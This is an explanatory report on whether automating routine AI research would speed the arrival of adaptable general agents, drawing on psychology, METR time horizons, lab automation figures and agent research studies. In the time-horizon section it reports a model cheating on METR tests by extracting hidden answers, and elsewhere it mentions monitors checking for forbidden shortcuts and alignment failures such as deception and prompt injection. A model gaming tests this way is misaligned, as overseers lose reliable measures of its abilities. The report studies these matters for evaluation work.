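# Would automating routine AI research bring adaptable general agents sooner?

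## The claim and the ideas behind it

AI research aims to make AI systems more capable. A researcher picks a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips and interprets the results. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Staff at the leading laboratories frequently report that models write most or all of their code, according to the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, and much of the rest of the job is also software engineering. It is an open question whether automating such work would bring sooner *fluid general agents*, which are AI systems that pursue goals across many domains and adapt to situations their training did not cover.

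An agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, might be given the job of monitoring a training run. If the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, starts to rise, the agent reads the logs, recognises a pattern from hundreds of earlier runs, goes back to the last good copy of the model and skips the batch of data that caused the trouble. The same agent may make no progress on a problem without precedents, such as a fault in a type of model nobody has trained before, or a small video game that comes with no rules or stated goal. The question is whether an agent that can handle this second kind of problem would arrive sooner if agents like the first took over most routine research.

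### Two kinds of ability

In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into these two abilities, which he called "fluid" and "crystallized". Fluid ability was a general capacity to see relations between things, new or old. Crystallized ability consisted of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which a person forms through fluid ability and can then use without fresh insight. In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) traces the idea through the two men's letters and concludes that Cattell took it from the psychologist Donald Hebb and renamed it.

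Hebb had been testing patients after brain surgery. One man, whose right temporal lobe had been removed to treat epilepsy, scored well above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles, and he seemed unimpaired in conversation. Hebb later proposed that a person may need intellectual power to first arrive at a superior response, but not necessarily to keep it. Similarly, a model trained on records of human insight can reproduce the response without having the power that first produced it.

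John Horn, Cattell's student and later his collaborator, illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who knows algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients, adds two shoes for each of the (100 − *x*)/2 patients who wear a pair, and gets *x* + (100 − *x*) = 100. A child who hasn't learned algebra may notice that half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so the shoes must average one per patient. The first solver uses crystallized ability, and the child uses fluid ability.

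Psychologists still use both concepts. As Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) explain in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, fluid ability usually means performance on figure puzzles and crystallized ability means performance on questions of fact. According to Cattell's "investment theory", people use fluid ability to build up crystallized ability. Studies that follow people over time give mixed evidence for this. When Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, fluid ability at the start did not significantly predict growth in crystallized ability. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* compares investment theory with a mutualism model, in which abilities help one another to grow.

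The hope for automated research is that stored skill can help produce adaptability, the reverse of what investment theory describes. Findings about schoolchildren cannot settle whether this works, because they concern how one mind develops, whereas here people and machines would be building a new system. The theory's terms can still be applied to AI systems. *Crystallized skill* is competence that comes from applying learned knowledge and practised procedures, and *fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and acquire new skills from little experience.

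### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, turned the distinction into a proposal for testing machines. He started from how people judge chess players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other tasks. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers can raise its skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. Any intelligence behind that skill is the developers', and the program's score reveals little about how it would do at anything else.

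Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The definition has four parts besides the skill itself:

- *scope*, the range of tasks under consideration;
- *priors*, the knowledge the system starts with;
- *experience*, the practice it gets;
- *generalization difficulty*, roughly how far the test situations depart from the practice.

If two systems have similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew beforehand, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In the formal version, an "intelligent system" is given a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen routine that must then handle new situations without further help. For a game-playing neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. This distinction matters for automated research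 because a laboratory can produce more and better skill programs every month without making the intelligent system behind them any more efficient.

Chollet also ranks skills by how widely they generalize. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known kind, such as classifying unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet credited only living things with it. On this account, general intelligence is a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks.

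Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. There is also a more practical worry about Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle risks measuring only aptitude for those puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related puzzles. These objections don't defeat the idea of measuring efficiency, but they do mean that a rising score on one such test is weak evidence of adaptability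 until other tests give similar results.

### Why the difference is one of degree in language models

Developers build today's leading systems by pre-training a large neural network on broad data and then training it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This report calls this approach *current methods*. Writers who apply Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence to these models mostly place them towards the crystallized end. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored models on ten abilities drawn from psychologists' map of human cognition and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. They found a "jagged" profile, with models proficient in areas that rely on knowledge but very weak at storing new long-term memories. Poor memory is a different fault from poor reasoning, but it makes the lack of fluid intelligence a more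 serious problem, because a system that cannot retain its solution to a new problem has to solve it again each time.

The models' intelligence is not purely crystallized, though. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs competitions on Chollet's puzzles, concluded that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence". They could adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they knew, as long as the underlying model had some knowledge of the broader domain. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), still described frontier models' reasoning as fundamentally limited by what their knowledge covers. Both conclusions are based on models from 2025, and models have since come close to the maximum score on the first ARC test.

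Crystallized and fluid intelligence are hard to separate cleanly because each can build on the other. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined a network that quickly proposed good moves with a search that looked ahead. The network looks crystallized and the search looks fluid, but the search relied on the network at every step, and in later versions the network was also trained on what the search found. Similarly, mathematicians can prove new theorems partly because they know old ones. Varied practice may also crystallize habits of exploring and dropping bad hypotheses, which help on unrehearsed tasks. The useful question about a model is how far from its training it can work, and how many attempts and how much computing that takes.

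### The work that AI systems would take over

How far crystallized skill can go in AI research depends on what the research consists of. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a full list. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, took their model from O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each, whose entries are far too coarse for this purpose. Their own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle:

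1. Deciding which questions deserve people and computing power.
2. Designing experiments that could answer them.
3. Building the code, data and tests that the experiments need.
4. Running the training, the evaluations and the finished systems.
5. Analysing what came out.
6. Communicating it to those who will decide what to do next.

The categories divide further. Running, for example, includes monitoring and rescuing runs in progress, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the service to users stable. The agent with the climbing loss belongs in the first group.

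Epoch AI also rates how far current systems automate each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person leads the work and AI assists. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective. They also warn that automated research may become so different from human research that a list of human tasks would not cover it. For example, AI systems might have no use for memos.

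Crystallized skill probably suits some stages much better than others. Much of building and running consists of *well-specified tasks*, which have a stated goal and a result that a person or a program can grade reliably. Deciding, such as whether to scale up a new training recipe, depends more on *research judgement*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers often call this skill taste. Epoch AI's list splits these decisions especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will handle them.

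### The launchpad claim

The argument that routine automation leads on to fluid general agents is a chain of four claims:

1. Crystallized skill is enough to do much of the work of AI research.
2. When AI systems speed up those tasks, research as a whole speeds up.
3. Faster research yields AI systems with fluid intelligence.
4. It yields them earlier than they would otherwise have come.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reports hearing a version of this from people who expect very rapid progress within five years. They think the laboratories are training models in narrow skills to produce an automated researcher, and that a million copies of it will then work out how to learn robustly from experience. Patel finds this "super implausible" because people have been looking for such a learning algorithm for most of a century, and the automated researcher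 would lack the basic learning abilities of a child.

That objection is serious if the machines have to invent the new algorithm themselves, but weaker if people keep supplying the ideas. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes an imaginary laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 investigate new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, so automation would let the 200 test many more directions even if the models produced no original ideas. Fluid intelligence could also come from the work of the 800, if refining current methods turns out to deepen it, and the launchpad claim needs only one of these routes to succeed.

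### Automation as a resting point

On the rival view, automation could spread very widely without AI becoming adaptable. In 2025, ARC Prize still considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce a paradigm-shifting innovation to be science fiction. But it argued that AI systems can reliably take over a type of task, with no new science, when the underlying model knows enough about the field and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. Gathering the knowledge and building the verifiers costs money, so automation advances field by field, wherever someone pays for it. The engineering side of AI research meets both conditions unusually well, so a laboratory could automate nearly all of it and get a steady supply of better models of the same kind.

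Patel illustrates what those models would lack with a conversation at dinner. A biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel argues that a training pipeline for each such task would never be worth building, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the small tasks change from day to day, and that human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

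Patel also infers from the laboratories' spending that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon, because a company that did would not pay to teach them Excel now. I think this inference is too quick. A company can sell the Excel skill today whatever it expects later, and Patel grants that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools once for every copy of a model. Still, he expects learning on the job to reach human level after perhaps another five to ten years of progress. The disagreement is about whether automating research would shorten that wait, and by how much.

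### What would break the chain

Any of the four claims could be false even if the ones before it are true, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim that crystallized skill can do much of the work of AI research would be wrong if agents passed research tests but could not do the same tasks in working laboratories. It would also be wrong if people spent as long checking and repairing the agents' work as they used to spend doing it themselves.

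Even if the agents perform well, research as a whole might not speed up, because the bottleneck could move to the chips or to the few people who make the decisions. Evidence of this would be a laboratory that had automated most of its tasks but whose models kept improving at the old rate, after accounting for any change in staff and computing power.

Testing whether faster research leads to fluid intelligence requires a different kind of measurement. The claim would fail if successive models improved quickly at familiar work but needed as much practice as before to master an unfamiliar task. As Chollet insists, the test tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the model, because otherwise the developers may have prepared the model for them.

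The claim about timing is the hardest to check, since nobody can observe the same years without automation. It would look doubtful if the decisive advance came from something automation had not affected, such as a larger computing budget that was already committed, or if laboratories that had automated little made the same advance independently at about the same time. Automation could even delay the advance. If it made refining current methods cheap and profitable enough, a laboratory might move people and chips out of the search for new ones, and the 200 would fall to 100.

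## Which research tasks AI systems now carry out

If crystallized skill is enough for much of AI research, agents should be succeeding at that work inside laboratories as well as on tests. Outsiders had little evidence to check this against until the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI published monthly success rates for the agents its researchers use, and it updated them in November. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released several measures of its own.

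### What makes a task easy to hand over

The skills a model has already learned work best on well-specified tasks when it has seen many similar ones and checking the result takes little time and few resources. Easy checking helps during training because reinforcement learning has to score each of a huge number of attempts. It also helps during use, because an agent that can run a test, see it fail and try again will complete many tasks it would have failed on the first attempt.

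To make training faster, engineers rewrite kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out operations such as multiplying two matrices. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, considers kernel design unusually suited to AI because a program can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's. Choosing a research direction is much harder to evaluate, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good, and researchers may still disagree then.

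Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. It warns that progress may have accelerated less on tasks that are harder to check.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that most AI research is on the easy side of this line. Researchers scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again, and many of their experiments are variations on earlier ones. They spend much of their day on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching runs.

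### One experiment from request to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training text contained fewer near-identical documents. She comes up with the idea and decides to use computing power on it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that people still set the company's priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. The news site Infobae reports that the researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, also credit people with the central ideas.

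She asks an agent for a plan. It proposes training two small models for the same number of steps, one on the full text and one on the filtered text. She points out that the filtered set is smaller, so the second model would see each document more often, and the comparison would mix the effect of filtering with the effect of repetition. The agent revises the plan, writes the filter and tests it on a few thousand documents.

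The researcher checks the settings before the launch, because a mistake there wastes the whole run. The agent can then work alone overnight, watching both runs and restarting either one if it crashes. In the morning it draws the graphs and writes a summary. She checks whether the gap between the two models is larger than chance differences between runs would produce. She then decides whether to try the filter on a bigger model.

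OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how often agents complete such steps without help. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

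| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs the finished model for users. The low rate there is a little surprising, since speed is easy to measure. It may be because a company's serving system is large and private, so a model has seen few examples like it, and because some faults appear only under the load of real users. Monitoring has the advantage of a long record of earlier runs and a metric that should be falling.

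An agent's chance of building, launching, monitoring, analysing and reporting an experiment alone would be about 5%, if we multiply the rates in the table and assume that success at each step is independent. This estimate is rough because the tasks behind the rates differ in length. It may also be too low, because an agent that manages the hardest step will probably manage the others too. Even so, it helps explain how agents can do most of the work in a laboratory while nearly every experiment still needs a person at some step.

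### How far to trust the success rates

In its first report, in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents had done what researchers asked, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months included at least one human intervention. The November figures count what agents did on their own and use a revised method, so they are not directly comparable with the September figures.

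According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, rather than from better models. For example, if a team at first gave agents only serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time, and later made monitoring two of every five tasks, the same agents' average success rate would rise to about 47%.

There is some sign of a shift in this direction. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But OpenAI also found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which would lower the average. Only a very large shift in the mix of tasks could explain the whole rise, so better models probably account for a good part of it. The published figures are not enough to determine how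 much, but giving each new model the same set of past tasks would measure the improvement from better models.

Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. At the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October. Infobae reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, eleven times the level in May. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous running. Two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times.

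These numbers measure what goes into research, so an agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds more to the total than one that fixes it in an hour. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct, as TechRadar notes in its account of the report.

### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, compared with low single digits before February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure that AI generates 50% of the company's new code. Both percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, but not how difficult the code was, how closely a person specified it or how long the review took.

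Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more relevant to the question because it covers all kinds of research work. It measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task when it can do most of it under a person's supervision, which matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. None of the tasks ran entirely without people.

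Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so outsiders have to trust both the company and those models. The index also uses a threshold, so if Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have pushed many of them past it at once. The jump to 26% would then overstate how much Claude's abilities had changed.

The third measure is a test in which Anthropic gives a model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The score is the average speed-up over the original code, which Clark lists as 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 that November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

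Those scores depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. If it leaves a lot, a model can apply the standard tricks one after another, and the gains multiply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a harder test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR started its agents from one of the latest records, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

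The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that human contributors need 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1%, so $10,000 of their work would yield around 4%. Stored skill seems to help an agent a lot with code that nobody has optimised, but much less once experts have made the familiar improvements. More recent models may do better.

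Since companies choose which figures to publish, Chan and colleagues propose a broader set that laboratories, governments and outside researchers could track. Some would test what AI can do, through research benchmarks and randomised trials that compare people with AI. Others would record what happens in practice:

- how researchers divide their time;
- how many researchers a company employs;
- how it distributes its computing power;
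- what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour;
- how far it uses AI in high-stakes decisions;
- what AI systems have permission to do.

The list also includes staff surveys, reviews of how well human oversight worked, and counts of incidents in which an AI system subverted the process. Chan and colleagues expect no single metric to track automation perfectly. The record of researchers' time may be the most useful one here. If agents wrote nearly all the code but researchers spent the hours they saved on checking it, the share of code written by agents would be just as high, but the time record would show no net saving.

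### Time horizons

METR's own best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and finds out how long skilled people take over each one. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

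where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. With β equal to 1, for example, it is a quarter of *h*. Neither number describes how long the agent itself runs, and an agent may finish a twelve-hour task far sooner than a person would.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The trend held up in January, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

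OpenAI's internal figures are far lower than METR's. In October, its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, eight months after Opus 4.6 reached 50% on twelve-hour tasks in METR's suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

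Part of the gap comes from how the two kinds of study measure human completion times. METR's testers are skilled programmers, but an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times sooner. A task that METR times at four hours could therefore take someone who works on that code every day under half an hour. METR's tasks are also tidier than real ones. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's critique of the whole approach, cites METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and few mistakes have serious consequences.

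Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The changing mix of tasks matters here too, because progress would look slower than it is if researchers gave better agents harder work. The time horizon is still a reasonable way to compare models, but it is a poor guide to how much of a laboratory's work an agent can take over.

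### Why measurement is getting harder

Lee points out that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest in the suite. Adding longer tasks is expensive because each attempt by a human tester may take days or weeks of skilled work.

Models have also begun to exploit the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Finding such loopholes takes resourcefulness, but a score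 obtained this way doesn't show whether the model can do the task.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement.

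In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are closer to the parts of research that agents have not taken over, but they take longer to grade, and the graders may disagree. METR had already started to broaden its methods by September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

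### Adaptation or wider practice

A model whose time horizon rises from one hour to twelve can do longer tasks, but those tasks may be just as familiar. Suppose a one-hour task consists of 100 routine steps and a single mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, an agent must get each step right about 99.3% of the time. A twelve-hour task of the same kind has 1,200 steps and requires about 99.94% reliability on each. The agent could therefore multiply its horizon by twelve just by practicing steps it already knew until it was reliable enough.

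Real tasks are more forgiving than this, because agents can notice and correct mistakes. Long tasks also bring surprises, such as a library that doesn't behave as documented, and an agent that works out what happened is adapting in a small way. So some of the rise probably reflects better handling of the unexpected. Clark admits it is difficult to tell inventiveness from "mastery of rote learning" when AI systems beat people on hard engineering and science tasks.

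A test could separate the two by varying how familiar tasks are while keeping their length constant. The testers would prepare pairs of tasks that take people equally long and that a program can grade in the same way. One task in each pair would use common tools, while the other would depend on something the testers had invented, such as a programming language with unusual rules, which neither the model nor its developers had seen. Human researchers would get the same manual and practice as the agents. If agents matched people on the familiar tasks but fell far behind on the new ones, their long horizons would come mostly from practice.

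The testers should then let both groups keep using the invented language and count how many attempts each needs to become competent, since Chollet's definition of intelligence is about the speed of learning. METR's judgement tasks cannot answer this question. An agent that fails to design a useful evaluation might be unable to adapt, or it might have a poor sense of what researchers find useful, and better training data might fix the second problem.

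Laboratories could also look for evidence in records they already have. In late July 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training and brought it back with significant new restrictions, and its teams had to reorganise their work. Agents' weekly success rates before and after the change would show how quickly they adapted to an environment they had not practised in. OpenAI would have to exclude tasks that the restrictions had made impossible, and check whether the agents had worked out the new rules themselves or had needed researchers to write instructions for them.

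## Whether AI can supply research ideas and judgement

Even an agent that never fails at a well-specified task needs someone to specify the task, as the researcher did in the experiment on near-identical documents. If people have to think of every experiment and interpret every result, research can go only as fast as they do, however many agents they have.

### Proposing, choosing and interpreting

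Proposing ideas is probably the easiest of these jobs to hand over to AI. Many new methods adapt or combine old ones, and a language model has read far more papers than any researcher. A bad proposal also wastes almost no time or compute until somebody tests it.

Choosing among ideas, which is research judgement in the strict sense, is harder because it means estimating, before there is any evidence, how likely each idea is to work and how valuable it would be. A team might have fifty plausible ideas but only enough chips to try five this week.

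Interpreting a surprising result draws on much of the same experience. Suppose the model trained on the filtered text performs worse than the other one. The filter might have a bug that deletes short documents. The repeated documents it removed might have been useful, because people tend to copy important texts more often. Or the test questions might come from sources that the filter thinned out. Each explanation calls for a different experiment, and an agent that only records that filtering doesn't work may discard a good idea.

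### Who had the ideas at OpenAI

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers to name the central ideas behind two recent models and the source of each. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the fullest account of their answers. The pre-training researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea and said models had helped implement them.

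Researchers described developing some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in post-training, the stage after pre-training, and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

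The two releases were only about eleven weeks apart, so this could be the start of a rapid change. It could also be chance, since only a few researchers answered and they relied on memory. People who talk a problem through with a colleague often can't say afterwards who had the idea, and the same is probably true with Codex. Researchers may also understate Codex's part because they want credit for their own work, or overstate it because their employer sells the tool.

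The exercise is also limited because it starts from ideas that succeeded. If Codex made 200 suggestions and two ended up in the model, Codex helped to propose ideas but people did nearly all the choosing. To find out whether this happened, OpenAI would have to record the source of each idea before anyone tested it, and keep the ideas that failed in the record.

OpenAI's researchers still rate AI below themselves at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. One pre-training researcher believed he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

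### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested proposing, choosing and interpreting together in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers online or in their training data. An agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper. An author of the original paper, who knew the question very well, then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

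One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, internet access and time on rented chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, and the team had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1.

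The agents had more trouble pursuing ideas than proposing them. Both graders said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on those hypotheses too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, largely because of tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed course. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had failed to build could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

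The agents coped with some surprises. When a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn its negative finding, the tables agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents did much worse when the evidence counted against the whole project. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later listed, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they didn't start again.

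Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had already answered the question in their own way, which could have made them less receptive to another approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

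No human team tried to answer the questions in six days, and the original research took months, so it is hard to know what score a good researcher would have got under the same conditions. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of resources does not explain why they gave up so early.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made a different mistake. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. But it found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not hold for the best current agents.

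### Agents with a score to raise

Agents do much better when people have already decided what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to build automated researchers to reduce ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can behave against its developers' intentions. These included deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The automated researchers worked on repairing small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training.

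For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, and picks a method to try.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any results.
3. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
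4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the gap to a perfect result the method has closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall. A method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified.

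On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the original size.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety, had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

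This comparison heavily favours the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure and could learn from every score, whereas the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, which left the agents little to beat. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

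The highest of the 150 scores is also partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores were normally distributed around the same true value, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above that value. The highest of four scores, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be only about one standard deviation above it. The extra benchmark shows that the agents' methods work, because it wasn't used to decide which method topped the leaderboard. But it doesn't show how they would compare with methods from people who could also iterate.

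Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a researcher's choice of starting point added little on these problems. Both groups still relied on human work, because they read the same published research. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey of that research lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

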